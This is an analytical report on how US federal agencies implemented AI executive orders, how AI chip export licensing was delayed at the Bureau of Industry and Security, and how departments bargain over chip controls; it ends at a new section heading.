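Most AI orders ask for reports, plans and guidance, so a search for final rules would miss nearly everything agencies did in response. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, instead checked each task in Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI, his December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in 2020. They listed every instruction, such as "shall publish" or "shall review", and noted which ones had deadlines. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had done each task. Where an instruction was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

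| Source of the requirements | Number | Verified as done | Not done | Could not be confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leadership order (2019) | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Trustworthy AI order (2020) | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

The counts in the table follow from the percentages that Lawrence and colleagues give. Their text lists 11 tasks as done, which leaves the total one short, and one of their tables swaps the headings for done and not done. Either way, they could verify only about a quarter of the requirements, so the abstract's "fewer than 40 percent" is accurate but makes the share sound higher than it was.

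Agencies did worse on the act of Congress than on the two executive orders, missing all four of its deadlines. The government's personnel office had to plan, and then create, a job category for AI specialists. The White House budget office had to issue a memorandum on buying and using AI by October 2021, and agencies had to publish plans for following it by April 2022. Agencies could not write the plans because the memorandum had not been issued. In the executive orders, agencies did better on tasks with a date and a specific product than on the rest, although they finished some late. A report to the president on cloud computing and a memorandum on regulating AI each came about 16 months late.

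The 2019 order required agencies with power to regulate to publish plans for AI by May 2021. Of 41 agencies that the authors judged likely to be covered, five had done so by late 2022. The Energy Department and the health department count equally among the five, although the Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the health department listed 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI and four regulations or other actions it was planning.

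The 2020 order required agencies to publish an inventory of their own uses of AI. Here the result depends heavily on which agencies belong in the count:

- 76% of all 220 agencies that the order might cover had published nothing.
- Among the 125 with more than 400 employees, 62% had published nothing.
- Among the 49 agencies that an earlier survey had found to be using AI, 47% had published nothing.

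The third figure is the best measure of disobedience, because an agency with no AI may have thought it had nothing to report. The published inventories were incomplete. The housing department reported no relevant uses, though the earlier survey had found at least one. Customs and Border Protection left out a facial recognition system for travellers that it described on its own public website.

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of capacity. Agencies had too few people who understood AI and too few senior officials who cared about the task. Fewer than 2% of new machine-learning PhDs went into government in 2020. They also cite a study of 22,000 regulations, which found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads held back the president's priority rules. Vague orders made things worse, because nobody had told agencies which of them the orders covered, how to decide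 what counted as AI, or whether an agency with nothing to report had to say so. When Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the responsible White House committee which agencies had to publish plans, they got no answer.

The findings leave room for other explanations. Officials may have put little effort into an order that Trump signed after losing an election, and the plans under his earlier order were due four months into Biden's presidency. Agencies may also put more effort into paperwork that benefits them. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration accounted for 36 of the Commerce Department's 49 listed uses of AI, and it was seeking money for AI projects, which it later received. The study cannot separate these causes because it did not measure capacity directly and had almost no comparable figures for policies outside AI.

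After the findings were released in December 2022, eight departments and agencies published an inventory or an explanation. Seven of the eight were large agencies over whose finances the White House budget office has special authority. Officials at these eight evidently could produce the document within months, so lack of capacity cannot fully explain their earlier delay. Outside inspection probably had some effect.

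### Biden's order, a year on

A second team at Stanford, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), repeated the exercise on Biden's 2023 order in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. The order and a budget office memorandum required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer by 27 May 2024 and publish a plan for complying with the memorandum by 27 September. The team used public records up to 20 October 2024 to examine 266 agencies. They also read the agencies' budget requests and interviewed some of the new officers.

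Most large agencies complied. Of the 35 largest, 33 had publicly named a chief AI officer and 30 had published a plan or a statement that they did not use AI. Nineteen of the 24 agencies that the budget office supervises most closely met the September deadline, and the other five were a few weeks late. Across all 266 agencies, however, only 80 had publicly named an officer. Among large agencies, 86% complied, whereas 12% of agencies had published plans under the 2019 order. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the earlier group included small commissions, but the improvement is real. Every closely supervised agency published a plan under the later order, while only three Cabinet departments had done so under the 2019 order.

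Several things had changed at once. The instructions were more specific, agencies had to post their AI inventories at a standard web address, each large agency had a named official responsible, and the White House paid more attention. Nobody can tell from these data how much each change contributed.

Auditors at the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, saw a similar improvement. According to Wang and colleagues, the auditors found in 2023 that agencies still had not completed key requirements of the AI in Government Act. They later examined thirteen AI management and hiring requirements in Biden's order that had been due in March 2024, and rated all of them fully implemented. These thirteen are not a fair sample of the whole order, because the auditors chose them and they had early deadlines. The White House said it had not missed a single deadline under the order,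 but outside researchers had trouble verifying this.

Agencies did less than the headline numbers suggest. Of the named officers, 89% already held another senior post, often as chief information officer, and only one came from outside government. Of the 42 agencies that published a full plan, 25 had written guidance on the use of generative AI. Fourteen mentioned safeguards, and nine explained how those safeguards worked. About 65% of agencies requested no money specifically for AI in their 2025 budgets. The others requested an average of $270,000 for the new officer's work, enough for one or two senior staff, except the Defense Department, which requested $435 million for its digital and AI office.

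The officers defended holding two jobs as practical, given tight deadlines and small budgets, though those at large agencies saw the benefits of a full-time post, according to FedScoop's *Stanford report*. One told the researchers that the council of chief AI officers had too little knowledge of AI. The researchers warned that rapid reporting deadlines risked "fueling a culture of compliance theater". The deadlines made compliance easier to see, but an officer with a second job and a September deadline will write the plan first and may never get to the safeguards.

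### A current example: the order on state AI laws

Trump's order of 11 December 2025 suits this kind of check because it sets several tasks, most with deadlines. The Federal Register text gives the deadlines as periods of 30 or 90 days, and *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, by the law firm Manatt, converts them to calendar dates. Evidence of what officials have done since comes mainly from a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *March 2026* (2026), an announcement by the consumer-protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), and an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In the table, "unconfirmed" means the official may or may not have acted.

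| Task | Official responsible | Due | Position in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Attorney general | 10 January 2026 | Done, by early March at the latest | Baker Botts |
| Publish a list of onerous state AI laws | Commerce secretary | 11 March 2026 | Unconfirmed | None |
| Issue a notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | Commerce secretary | 11 March 2026 | Notice unconfirmed; no sign by mid-June that the government had withheld money | ABC News |
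| Issue a policy statement on when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | FTC chairman | 11 March 2026 | Late: a draft in July, final version unconfirmed | FTC |
| Open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the Commerce list | Unconfirmed | None |
| Draft a bill to override state laws | Two White House advisers | No date | Done by mid-June, as a policy framework for Congress | ABC News |

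The task force was the easiest item to carry out, since an attorney general can create one by signing a memorandum, but using it is harder. By mid-June the White House had given no indication that it had taken a state to court over an AI law, according to ABC News. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting Musk's company xAI in its lawsuit over a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. Such a statement gives the government's opinion in someone else's lawsuit and commits it to much less than a suit of its own. The filing also fits badly with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

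The department has since created another AI task force, which is easy to confuse with the first. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a group that coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Anyone who took that November announcement as completing the December order's first task would have the wrong task force and a date ten months too late.

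The Commerce list matters most because other steps depend on it. Baker Botts put the broadband money at stake at about $21 billion. Manatt's calendar gives 9 June 2026 as the FCC's deadline, but that date assumes the commerce secretary published the list on the last permitted day. If he never publishes it, the FCC chairman can do nothing without missing a deadline. The plans under the AI in Government Act likewise never came due, because they depended on a memorandum nobody had written. Nearly two dozen state attorneys general opposed to the order wrote to the FCC on 19 December 2025, eight days after the signing, without waiting for either official to act. They asked it not to override state AI laws, according to the law firm Sidley's *Unpacking the December 11, 2025 Executive Order*.

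The FTC is the only agency here clearly documented as missing its deadline. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), it released its draft policy statement on 1 July, 112 days late, after a 2–0 vote, and took comments until 31 July. Agencies can normally issue a policy statement without seeking comments, so the commission chose a slower route than the order required.

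Kennedy and Rudalevige's findings suggest that an independent commission would show some reluctance to carry out a White House order, but there is little sign of it in the draft. In it, the commission argues, as Trump asked, that a company that steers its AI system towards an undisclosed aim may be deceiving its customers, which federal law forbids, and that a state law requiring it to do so must give way. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the draft as carrying out the president's directive. The commission may also be less insulated than it used to be. In February 2025, according to the Federal Register text, Trump ordered "so-called independent agencies" to send their significant rules to the White House budget office for review before publication. Extra work and legal caution explain the delay at least as well as resistance does.

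Even a statement issued on time might have changed little. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in its comments (EFF, 2026) that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left alone. If that is right, the FTC chairman could carry out the instruction in full and state laws would stand as before. The group also objected that the plan would make the FTC a judge of which AI outputs are accurate, in breach of the First Amendment.

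### What the paperwork misses

Public records can show that a document exists, when it appeared and who issued it, which is enough to establish that an agency was late. They are much weaker evidence that an agency did nothing. Lawrence and colleagues could not determine whether agencies had carried out 26 of the 45 requirements they examined, and the inventory rule exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, whose uses of AI may be among the most consequential.

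Records also provide little evidence of whether the order achieved its purpose. Trump wanted fewer state AI laws, but state legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit quoted by ABC News. Illinois legislators passed a bill, since signed, that requires large AI developers to hire independent auditors. Its sponsor dismissed the president's threat, saying "we're pretty independent". If officials had met every deadline in the December order, a tracker would have shown full compliance even as the number of state bills rose.

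The opposite mistake is also possible, because a threat can work before any agency acts on it. A governor who fears losing the state's broadband money may quietly drop a bill, and no federal document will record it. Colorado's AI law was the only one that Trump singled out in the December order, and the state had revised it by the time the FTC published its draft. The order may have contributed to the revision, or Colorado's politicians and companies may have brought it about on their own. An investigator would have to ask the people who negotiated the new text, because a list of met and missed deadlines doesn't show why the state revised the law.

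## Staff losses and licence delays at the export control bureau

Trump's order on state AI laws gave officials a short list of one-time tasks, but selling American AI chips abroad depends on officials making thousands of routine decisions every month. The Action Plan of July 2025 called for the United States to export its "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, to every country willing to join its alliance. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that the plan also called for stronger enforcement against diversion, the rerouting of chips to buyers who are not allowed to have them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to do both jobs, and since early 2025 it has had fewer people to handle licences.

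### From departures to delays

Staff losses delay exports because experienced officers take with them their knowledge of the products, the rules and the usual buyers. The remaining officers need longer for each application, or have no superior with the authority to sign it, so a queue forms. Senior officials then start making decisions that their juniors used to make, which creates a second queue, and exporters have to wait or give up the sale.

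A modest loss of staff can cause a long delay. If an office that receives and decides 100 applications a day loses a fifth of its capacity, 20 applications a day pile up. After 125 working days, or about six months, 2,500 are waiting, and a new one will spend about 31 working days in the queue. Replacing the lost staff would stop the queue from growing, but to shorten it the office would have to decide more than 100 applications a day.

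Bloomberg reporters found most of these steps at BIS. Their investigation appeared in April 2026 as Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) and in full as Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. They drew on more than 20 unnamed people and on two counts of staff:

- Nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in the Export Administration, the unit that handles licences and writes rules, had left. The 218 came from Biden's budget request of March 2024, and the reporters identified departures from LinkedIn profiles, the bureau's website and interviews.
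- The whole bureau had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a fall of 19%, according to the government's personnel office.

The second figure is easy to confuse with a similar one for the whole Commerce Department. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Lutnick in July 2026 that his department had lost roughly 20% of its staff. That figure counts departures without subtracting new hires. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Workforce* (2026) reports that departures from Commerce in 2025 equalled 21% of its workforce, but its total staff fell by 14%, from 48,804 to 42,084. The periods differ slightly, but BIS seems to have shrunk faster than the department as a whole.

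Many of those who left BIS were senior. Ten of the 12 top posts in the Export Administration changed hands after the start of 2025, and some were held by three different people. At least 13 officials at the level of division director or above retired, resigned or were forced out, and nine of them had worked there for a decade or more under presidents of both parties. The director responsible for semiconductor licences left, as did at least 15 licensing officers. The Export Administration had no permanent head, because Trump's nomination of Landon Heid for the post had been withdrawn.

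Part of the cause was another of Trump's positions, that the federal workforce should be smaller. Agencies offered staff incentives to resign, froze hiring and dismissed recent recruits. Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Licensing Has Almost Become Stagnant, Former Official Says* (2025) quotes Ron Kirk, a former US trade representative, who linked the near-standstill in licensing to cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. The White House budget office also blocked about $20 million of the bureau's money in March 2025, more than 10% of its budget, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025). The officials who made these cuts were obeying the president, but the cuts made his export aim harder to reach.

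### How long exporters wait

By law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must decide a licence application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days. Sources disagree on whether it usually does. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 gives an average of 62 days. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers, gave Bloomberg a higher figure from its members. Two surveys of exporters report much worse results. One is *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Zheng (2026) reports the other for the US-China Business Council, a trade group, in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*.

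| Who measured | Which licences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | All decided in fiscal 2023 | 38 days on average |
| BIS | All decided in 2024 | 60 days on average |
| BIS | All decided in 2025 | 62 days on average |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Members' chip exports to allies, first half of 2025 | 76 days on average |
| CSIS | Those of 31 technology exporters, early 2026 | 56% of firms reported an average above 180 days |
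| Zheng | Those of 31 firms trading with China, July 2026 | 66% had licences pending for at least three months, 31% for one to two years |

Bloomberg compared the 76 days with the 38 and called the wait roughly double, but the two figures may not cover the same kind of licence. The 76-day figure comes from an industry group with a stake in faster approval and covers chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain, while the 38-day figure covers everything BIS licenses, from firearms to fracking equipment. A person familiar with the bureau's operations, who gave Bloomberg much of the administration's side, said that chips bound for allies need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, the 76-day figure is for unusually difficult cases.

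BIS's own averages are more comparable with one another, and they complicate the staffing explanation. The average rose by 24 days between fiscal 2023 and 2025, but 22 of those days had been added by 2024, before Trump took office and the departures began. The bureau was already struggling to keep up with a heavier workload, which Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) attributes to new controls on China and Russia and to the transfer of some firearms licensing from the State Department. BIS had last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016.

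Average processing time includes applications only once they are decided, so it can also hide a growing queue. If an office decides 80 of 100 applications in 40 days each and leaves the other 20 untouched for a year, its average that year is 40 days. This may be why BIS can report an average of 62 days while many exporters report waits of six months or more.

Both surveys had only 31 usable responses, and firms with bad experiences had more reason to answer. CSIS reached its respondents through three industry associations, and about two-thirds of the respondents worked in semiconductors. Neither survey separates AI chips from other goods. The surveys are good evidence that some large exporters waited far beyond the legal limit, but they cannot show how common such waits were.

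The commercial damage is still plausible. In the CSIS survey, 54% of firms said they had lost business because of delays, and 20% were restructuring their operations to avoid certain controlled items. Some 73% of Zheng's respondents had lost sales to Chinese competitors. BIS will count a licence as processed even if it arrives after the customer has bought elsewhere, too late to help the president's export aim.

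### Decisions taken at the top

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, has taken a much closer interest in individual licences than his predecessors did. According to Bloomberg's sources, he has insisted since 2025 on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and a computer system now lets him block any of them. The sources said Lutnick also often demanded the final word, and delayed everything from chip licences to staff travel. The regulations give the under secretary one defined task in licensing, settling appeals, so an exporter whose application Kessler had blocked would have to appeal to him.

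Kessler's review slows licensing because the bureau handles so many applications. BIS decided about 30,500 in 2025, or roughly 122 each working day. At five minutes each, he would need about ten hours a day to review them, and he also oversees the investigations behind Trump's tariffs on steel, cars and other goods. He must either skim most applications or let them wait. In Pressman and Wildavsky's terms, his review adds a clearance to almost every application.

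Companies have responded by going straight to Kessler. When they complained about delays, he told them to call him to have a licence approved, Bloomberg's sources said. William Reinsch, a former head of the bureau, wrote in CSIS's *Management Matters* that the only reliable way to get action was for a senior company official to meet Kessler in person. Several firms in the CSIS survey had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, and 94% of the surveyed firms were large.

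Reinsch's column argues for relying on career staff. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of Kessler's job in Trump's first term, defends Kessler. She told Bloomberg that he takes national security "quite seriously" and praised him for replacing Biden's planned caps on chip exports to whole countries with strict, confidential conditions for each case. That may well be the better policy, but it needs more staff. An officer can apply a cap or a presumption of denial quickly, while case-by-case review, which BIS adopted in January 2026 for some advanced chips bound for China, requires someone to check each exporter's security, testing and production arrangements.

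### The administration's reply

Commerce Department spokespeople declined to comment on the Bloomberg investigation. The White House and the person familiar with the bureau's operations replied, and the bureau later replied in its annual report.

- **Fewer applications.** The person said that applications fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025.
- **The shutdown.** The government closed for 43 days in late 2025, which slowed reviews at Commerce and at the other departments that examine licences.
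- **Normal speed.** BIS said that 62 days was well within the 90-day limit and about the same as in 2024.
- **Deliberate scrutiny.** Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, said the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping decisions" had ended. BIS added that the Biden administration had granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign firms, whereas it had granted 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025.
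- **Disputed accounts.** Several people said that staff groaned when Kessler told them in February 2026 that licensing had not paused and that the statistics showed no change. The person called the accounts of that meeting and of Lutnick's role false. Officials had tightened control, the person said, but this had not caused a backlog, and many of those who left were disgruntled workers unwilling to change how they did their jobs.

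The first two replies explain much of the fall in output. Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that processed licences dropped by roughly 25% in 2025. If output falls in proportion to both applications and working days, 15% fewer applications and 43 lost days would produce a drop of almost exactly 25% (0.85 × 322/365 = 0.75). This calculation favours the administration, since an office receiving fewer applications should have had time to catch up, but the 25% drop is still poor evidence of damage from staff losses. BIS's own total is about 20% below the nearly 38,000 applications it processed in fiscal 2023.

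Neither reply explains the long waits early in 2025, months before the shutdown. Soon after Trump took office, officials told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and the pause was still in place in March, according to a person familiar with it and photographs of an officer's written procedures. If so, some of the delay came from an instruction and would have happened even with a full staff. Exporters also disagree with BIS about how easy it is to reach. The bureau reported answering 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before, but some of the extra inquiries may have come from exporters asking what had happened to their licences.

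### Money for agents, not licensing officers

Congress raised BIS's budget by 23% to $235 million for fiscal 2026. Most of the new money went to enforcement, whose agents cannot grant licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) had already proposed nearly tripling the defence-related budget for enforcement, from $55 million in 2024 to $158 million, while raising the Export Administration's from $35 million to $41 million.

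The request for fiscal 2027 goes further in the same direction. Kessler told a House committee, in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), that he wanted to expand enforcement from 299 to 669 positions. The Export Administration would gain 38 positions, for engineers and technical experts who would "support enforcement". A prosecutor cannot prove that an exporter needed a licence until someone has assessed the product, so more agents mean more work for the unit that is already short of specialists, unless the new engineers arrive first.

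Lutnick had a financial reason for this choice. He told another House committee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Fines are easy to count, but sales lost to slow licences appear only in exporters' accounts. BIS also aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026, nearly replacing the 101 it had lost. If most of the recruits were agents, the bureau could return to its old size with its licensing unit still depleted.

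A long-term workforce plan might have exposed the mismatch. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) recommended one, and the Commerce Department agreed. But in December 2025 the department told the auditors that it did not plan to respond further to any of their recommendations.

### Allegations about smuggling cases

Enforcement seemed to be working, as BIS reported that penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In November 2026, however, a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, brought the bureau's handling of chip smuggling under scrutiny. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes a new interim final rule as the first policy response.

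Some former Commerce officials then described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), and alleged that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. CBS News published a second story, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), on 3 December. According to the passages in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China almost stopped in 2025. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said, and frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI.

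These are allegations, and Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December. The administration's public record suggests otherwise. Kessler told Congress in July that BIS was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever". In March 2026, prosecutors in the Super Micro case charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China unlawfully. BIS was a lead investigator in that case, so at least one large chip investigation continued.

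The record penalties are still compatible with the former officials' account. One settlement, with the chip-design software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties that BIS imposed in 2025. A settlement closes an old case, so a bureau can collect record fines while its new cases stall. Kessler has also said that investigations stall because his agents have more cases than they can handle. More agents would help if he is right, but if the former officials are right, the new agents would face the same obstruction from above.

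### Delay as an undeclared policy

Slow licensing keeps technology out of foreign hands while the delay lasts, so it could be an unannounced restrictive policy. Imran Khalid's *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) rejects this argument. Defenders of the system say that friction slows China's military and industry, but Khalid cites Zheng's survey, in which 82% of firms said their pending licences covered goods with comparable foreign alternatives. In such cases, the American company loses the sale and the delay does China little harm. Khalid concedes that the figure comes from the exporters' own lobby.

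Part of the restriction is now declared policy. The White House and BIS publicly defend tighter scrutiny, especially of blacklisted companies, and a long wait for a licence to sell to one of them is consistent with that position. The CSIS survey also suggests deliberate delay on sales to China. Several firms said their applications were stuck at the final approval stage while staff waited for guidance from BIS leaders, a delay that more licensing officers would not shorten.

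The remaining delays look more like failure than policy. In the CSIS survey, firms that did not have China as a main market still reported a median wait of 135 days, compared with 210 for firms that did, although the first group had only seven firms. Respondents also said that BIS took a long time to assign an officer to their case and had too few staff who understood semiconductors. No official has argued that allied buyers should wait this long, and the Action Plan promised them the opposite.

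BIS has also been slow to restrict exports. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind Biden's rule on worldwide chip exports, but by mid-2026 it had neither formally rescinded it nor replaced it. It added no companies to the Entity List in the first half of 2026. In November, Raw Story's *Trump’s cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown* (2026) relayed an Axios report that Lutnick was holding up a measure to keep Nvidia chips from China. The administration disputes this. Trade talks with China may explain some of the delay. But if BIS's leaders were delaying licences in order to restrict exports, they would have little reason to delay restrictions too.

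The available evidence suggests that the delays came from a mix of staffing problems that began before 2025, cuts that the president ordered, and appointees who took over decisions themselves. This explanation does not depend on career officials having resisted the export drive. In her July letter, Warren asked Lutnick and Kessler whether reduced staffing had caused the delays and whether they were personally reviewing applications, and she requested answers by 12 August. BIS could settle much of the argument by publishing how many applications are pending, for which countries and at what stage of review.

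## How departments bargain over AI chip controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences and publishes export rules, but officials at the Defense, State and Energy departments can object to a licence, and almost any department can object to a rule. Since 2022, officials have repeatedly fought over who may buy advanced AI chips, and Commerce officials have rarely won.

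### One licence, four departments

Suppose an American company applies to BIS for a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia. Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), set out how officials must handle such applications. BIS's current regulation, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, follows the order closely.

BIS has nine days after registering an application to check it, ask for missing information and send it to the other departments. Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear proliferation, and State at all of these and at matters such as terrorism and sanctions. Each department can tell BIS in advance that it does not need to see certain kinds of application. For the rest, it has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that recommends refusal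 must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

If the departments agree on an application, BIS decides accordingly. If they disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, and a department that objects to the committee's decision can appeal three more times.

| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Latest day |
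|---|---|---|---|
| Check and referral | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy, separately | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the commerce secretary appoints | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal | Any dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Appeal | The head of a dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
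| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the president | The head of a dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to exactly the 90 days that the law allows. The president has no deadline.

Commerce has the most power at the lowest level, where the chair of the Operating Committee hears every department but decides alone. The decision stands unless a department appeals within five days. At the two higher levels Commerce has one vote, so State, Defense and Energy can together overrule it. Clinton's order gave a fifth vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which has since become part of the State Department. That leaves four voters, and the order has no rule for a tie.

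A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign a department's first appeal, and the department's head must sign the next. Few single sales matter enough for a cabinet secretary to write to the president, so the chair's decision probably stands in most disputes. But the chair knows which departments could win a vote, and therefore has a reason to give them part of what they want.

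An official who dislikes a sale can also delay it without objecting. The 90-day limit excludes time spent waiting for the applicant to answer a reviewer's questions, for officials to check a foreign buyer, and for the State Department to get assurances from the buyer's government. If Defense asks for a document that takes the company two months to produce, those two months do not count, so an application can be 150 days old and still be within the limit. Some of the difference between BIS's waiting times and the much longer ones exporters report may come from counting these days differently. The fixed deadlines are also less strict than they look. The regulation requires the Operating Committee's chair to decide within 14 days, but BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* describes this as what happens "on average".

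The procedure works poorly when nobody makes a decision. A department can appeal if the chair approves or refuses a licence, but it has far fewer options when BIS holds an application, as exporters complained it did in 2025. Any department head can ask the cabinet-level board to take up a licence that raises a major policy issue, but the board only makes recommendations to the commerce secretary. Clinton also stated that his order gives nobody a right to sue, so an exporter cannot use it to enforce the 90 days in court. Congress had doubts about the process too, and in a 2018 provision reproduced by vLex, a legal database, it told the president to review how departments settle licence disputes and to report within 180 days.

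The Treasury has no vote at any level of export license review. Commerce may send it an application or invite it to a meeting, but a treasury secretary who wants stricter chip controls has to pursue them outside that process.

### A draft rule on its way out

Rules determine which sales need a licence, so a department can gain more by changing one rule than it loses in a hundred licence disputes. The process for writing rules is also looser than the one for settling licence disputes. BIS officials write a draft, the commerce secretary approves it, and Commerce sends it to the White House budget office. Rule reviewers there circulate the draft to other departments, which comment and object. BIS then revises the text, and Commerce publishes it once the reviewers are satisfied.

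At each step someone can hold the draft up.

- BIS officials can put off writing it, since no deadline applies unless Congress or the president sets one.
- The commerce secretary can refuse to sign.
- The budget office can keep the draft, return it or ask for changes. The 1993 order on rule review gives it 90 days, which it can extend.
- Other departments do not vote, but they can object in writing and ask the White House to intervene. If the reviewers cannot settle the dispute, the president or vice president decides.
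- Commerce can withdraw the draft at any time before publication.

Export rules can take effect without public comment, so chip makers and foreign governments often have no formal chance to object first. They lobby the White House or other departments instead, which makes the government's internal review the main place to stop a rule.

The president's trade negotiators can give up a restriction even after it has passed every clearance and been published. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. About six weeks later, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended that extension. According to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*, the suspension was part of a trade truce with China. Lutnick told senators that the rule was a smart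 thing to consider but "part of the balance of that full trade agreement".

### The White House leads, 2021 to 2023

The first broad controls on AI chips began in the White House. The Wire China, a magazine that covers China's economy, traced their history in 2025 by interviewing more than two dozen current and former officials. Several researchers at a Georgetown University think tank and on a congressional commission had argued for cutting China off from advanced chips and the machines that make them. By 2021 many of them were working for Biden at the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, or at the White House science office. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, got Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to agree to the controls, with backing from the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. A former Commerce official recalled that Chhabra's group stretched existing law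 as far as it could.

Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but officials spent months trying to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to join in. Meanwhile, Nvidia was about to begin full production of its H100, then its most powerful chip. In August the government privately told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China. Sullivan said in a speech on 16 September that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. BIS published the full rule on 7 October without waiting for the allies. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said that month, "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it."

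The NSC gained most from this, and Commerce supplied the legal authority and much of the work. The case illustrates Krasner's point about presidents, because Biden chose the people who pushed the policy and approved the result. The implementation gap was also small, as the rule closely matched what Sullivan had announced. But Biden's own guidance had been mixed enough to support either a short or a long list of banned chips. Former officials remember him telling the team to "use a scalpel" on chips and to "go for the jugular" in competition with China more widely.

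The clearest clash between the White House and Commerce came a year later, over an update to the rule. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 limits by designing the A800 and H800, modified chips that it could still sell in China. Officials debated for months how powerful a chip had to be for the ban to apply. The Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The other three departments and the White House rejected this, according to one person who spoke to The Wire China. The update took effect on 17 November 2023 and banned both modified chips (BIS, 2023).

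Commerce lost that argument but gained something else it wanted. Raimondo favoured extending the licence requirement to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and the update did so. This looks like bargaining, in which a department that deals with exporters every day took their side on the issue with the most money at stake. But Raimondo's role at Commerce does not fully explain her behaviour, since she also pressed Japan and the Netherlands hard to match the American rules. The account of the rejection comes from a single unnamed source, and Raimondo did not respond to the magazine.

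### A rule that nobody enforced or repealed

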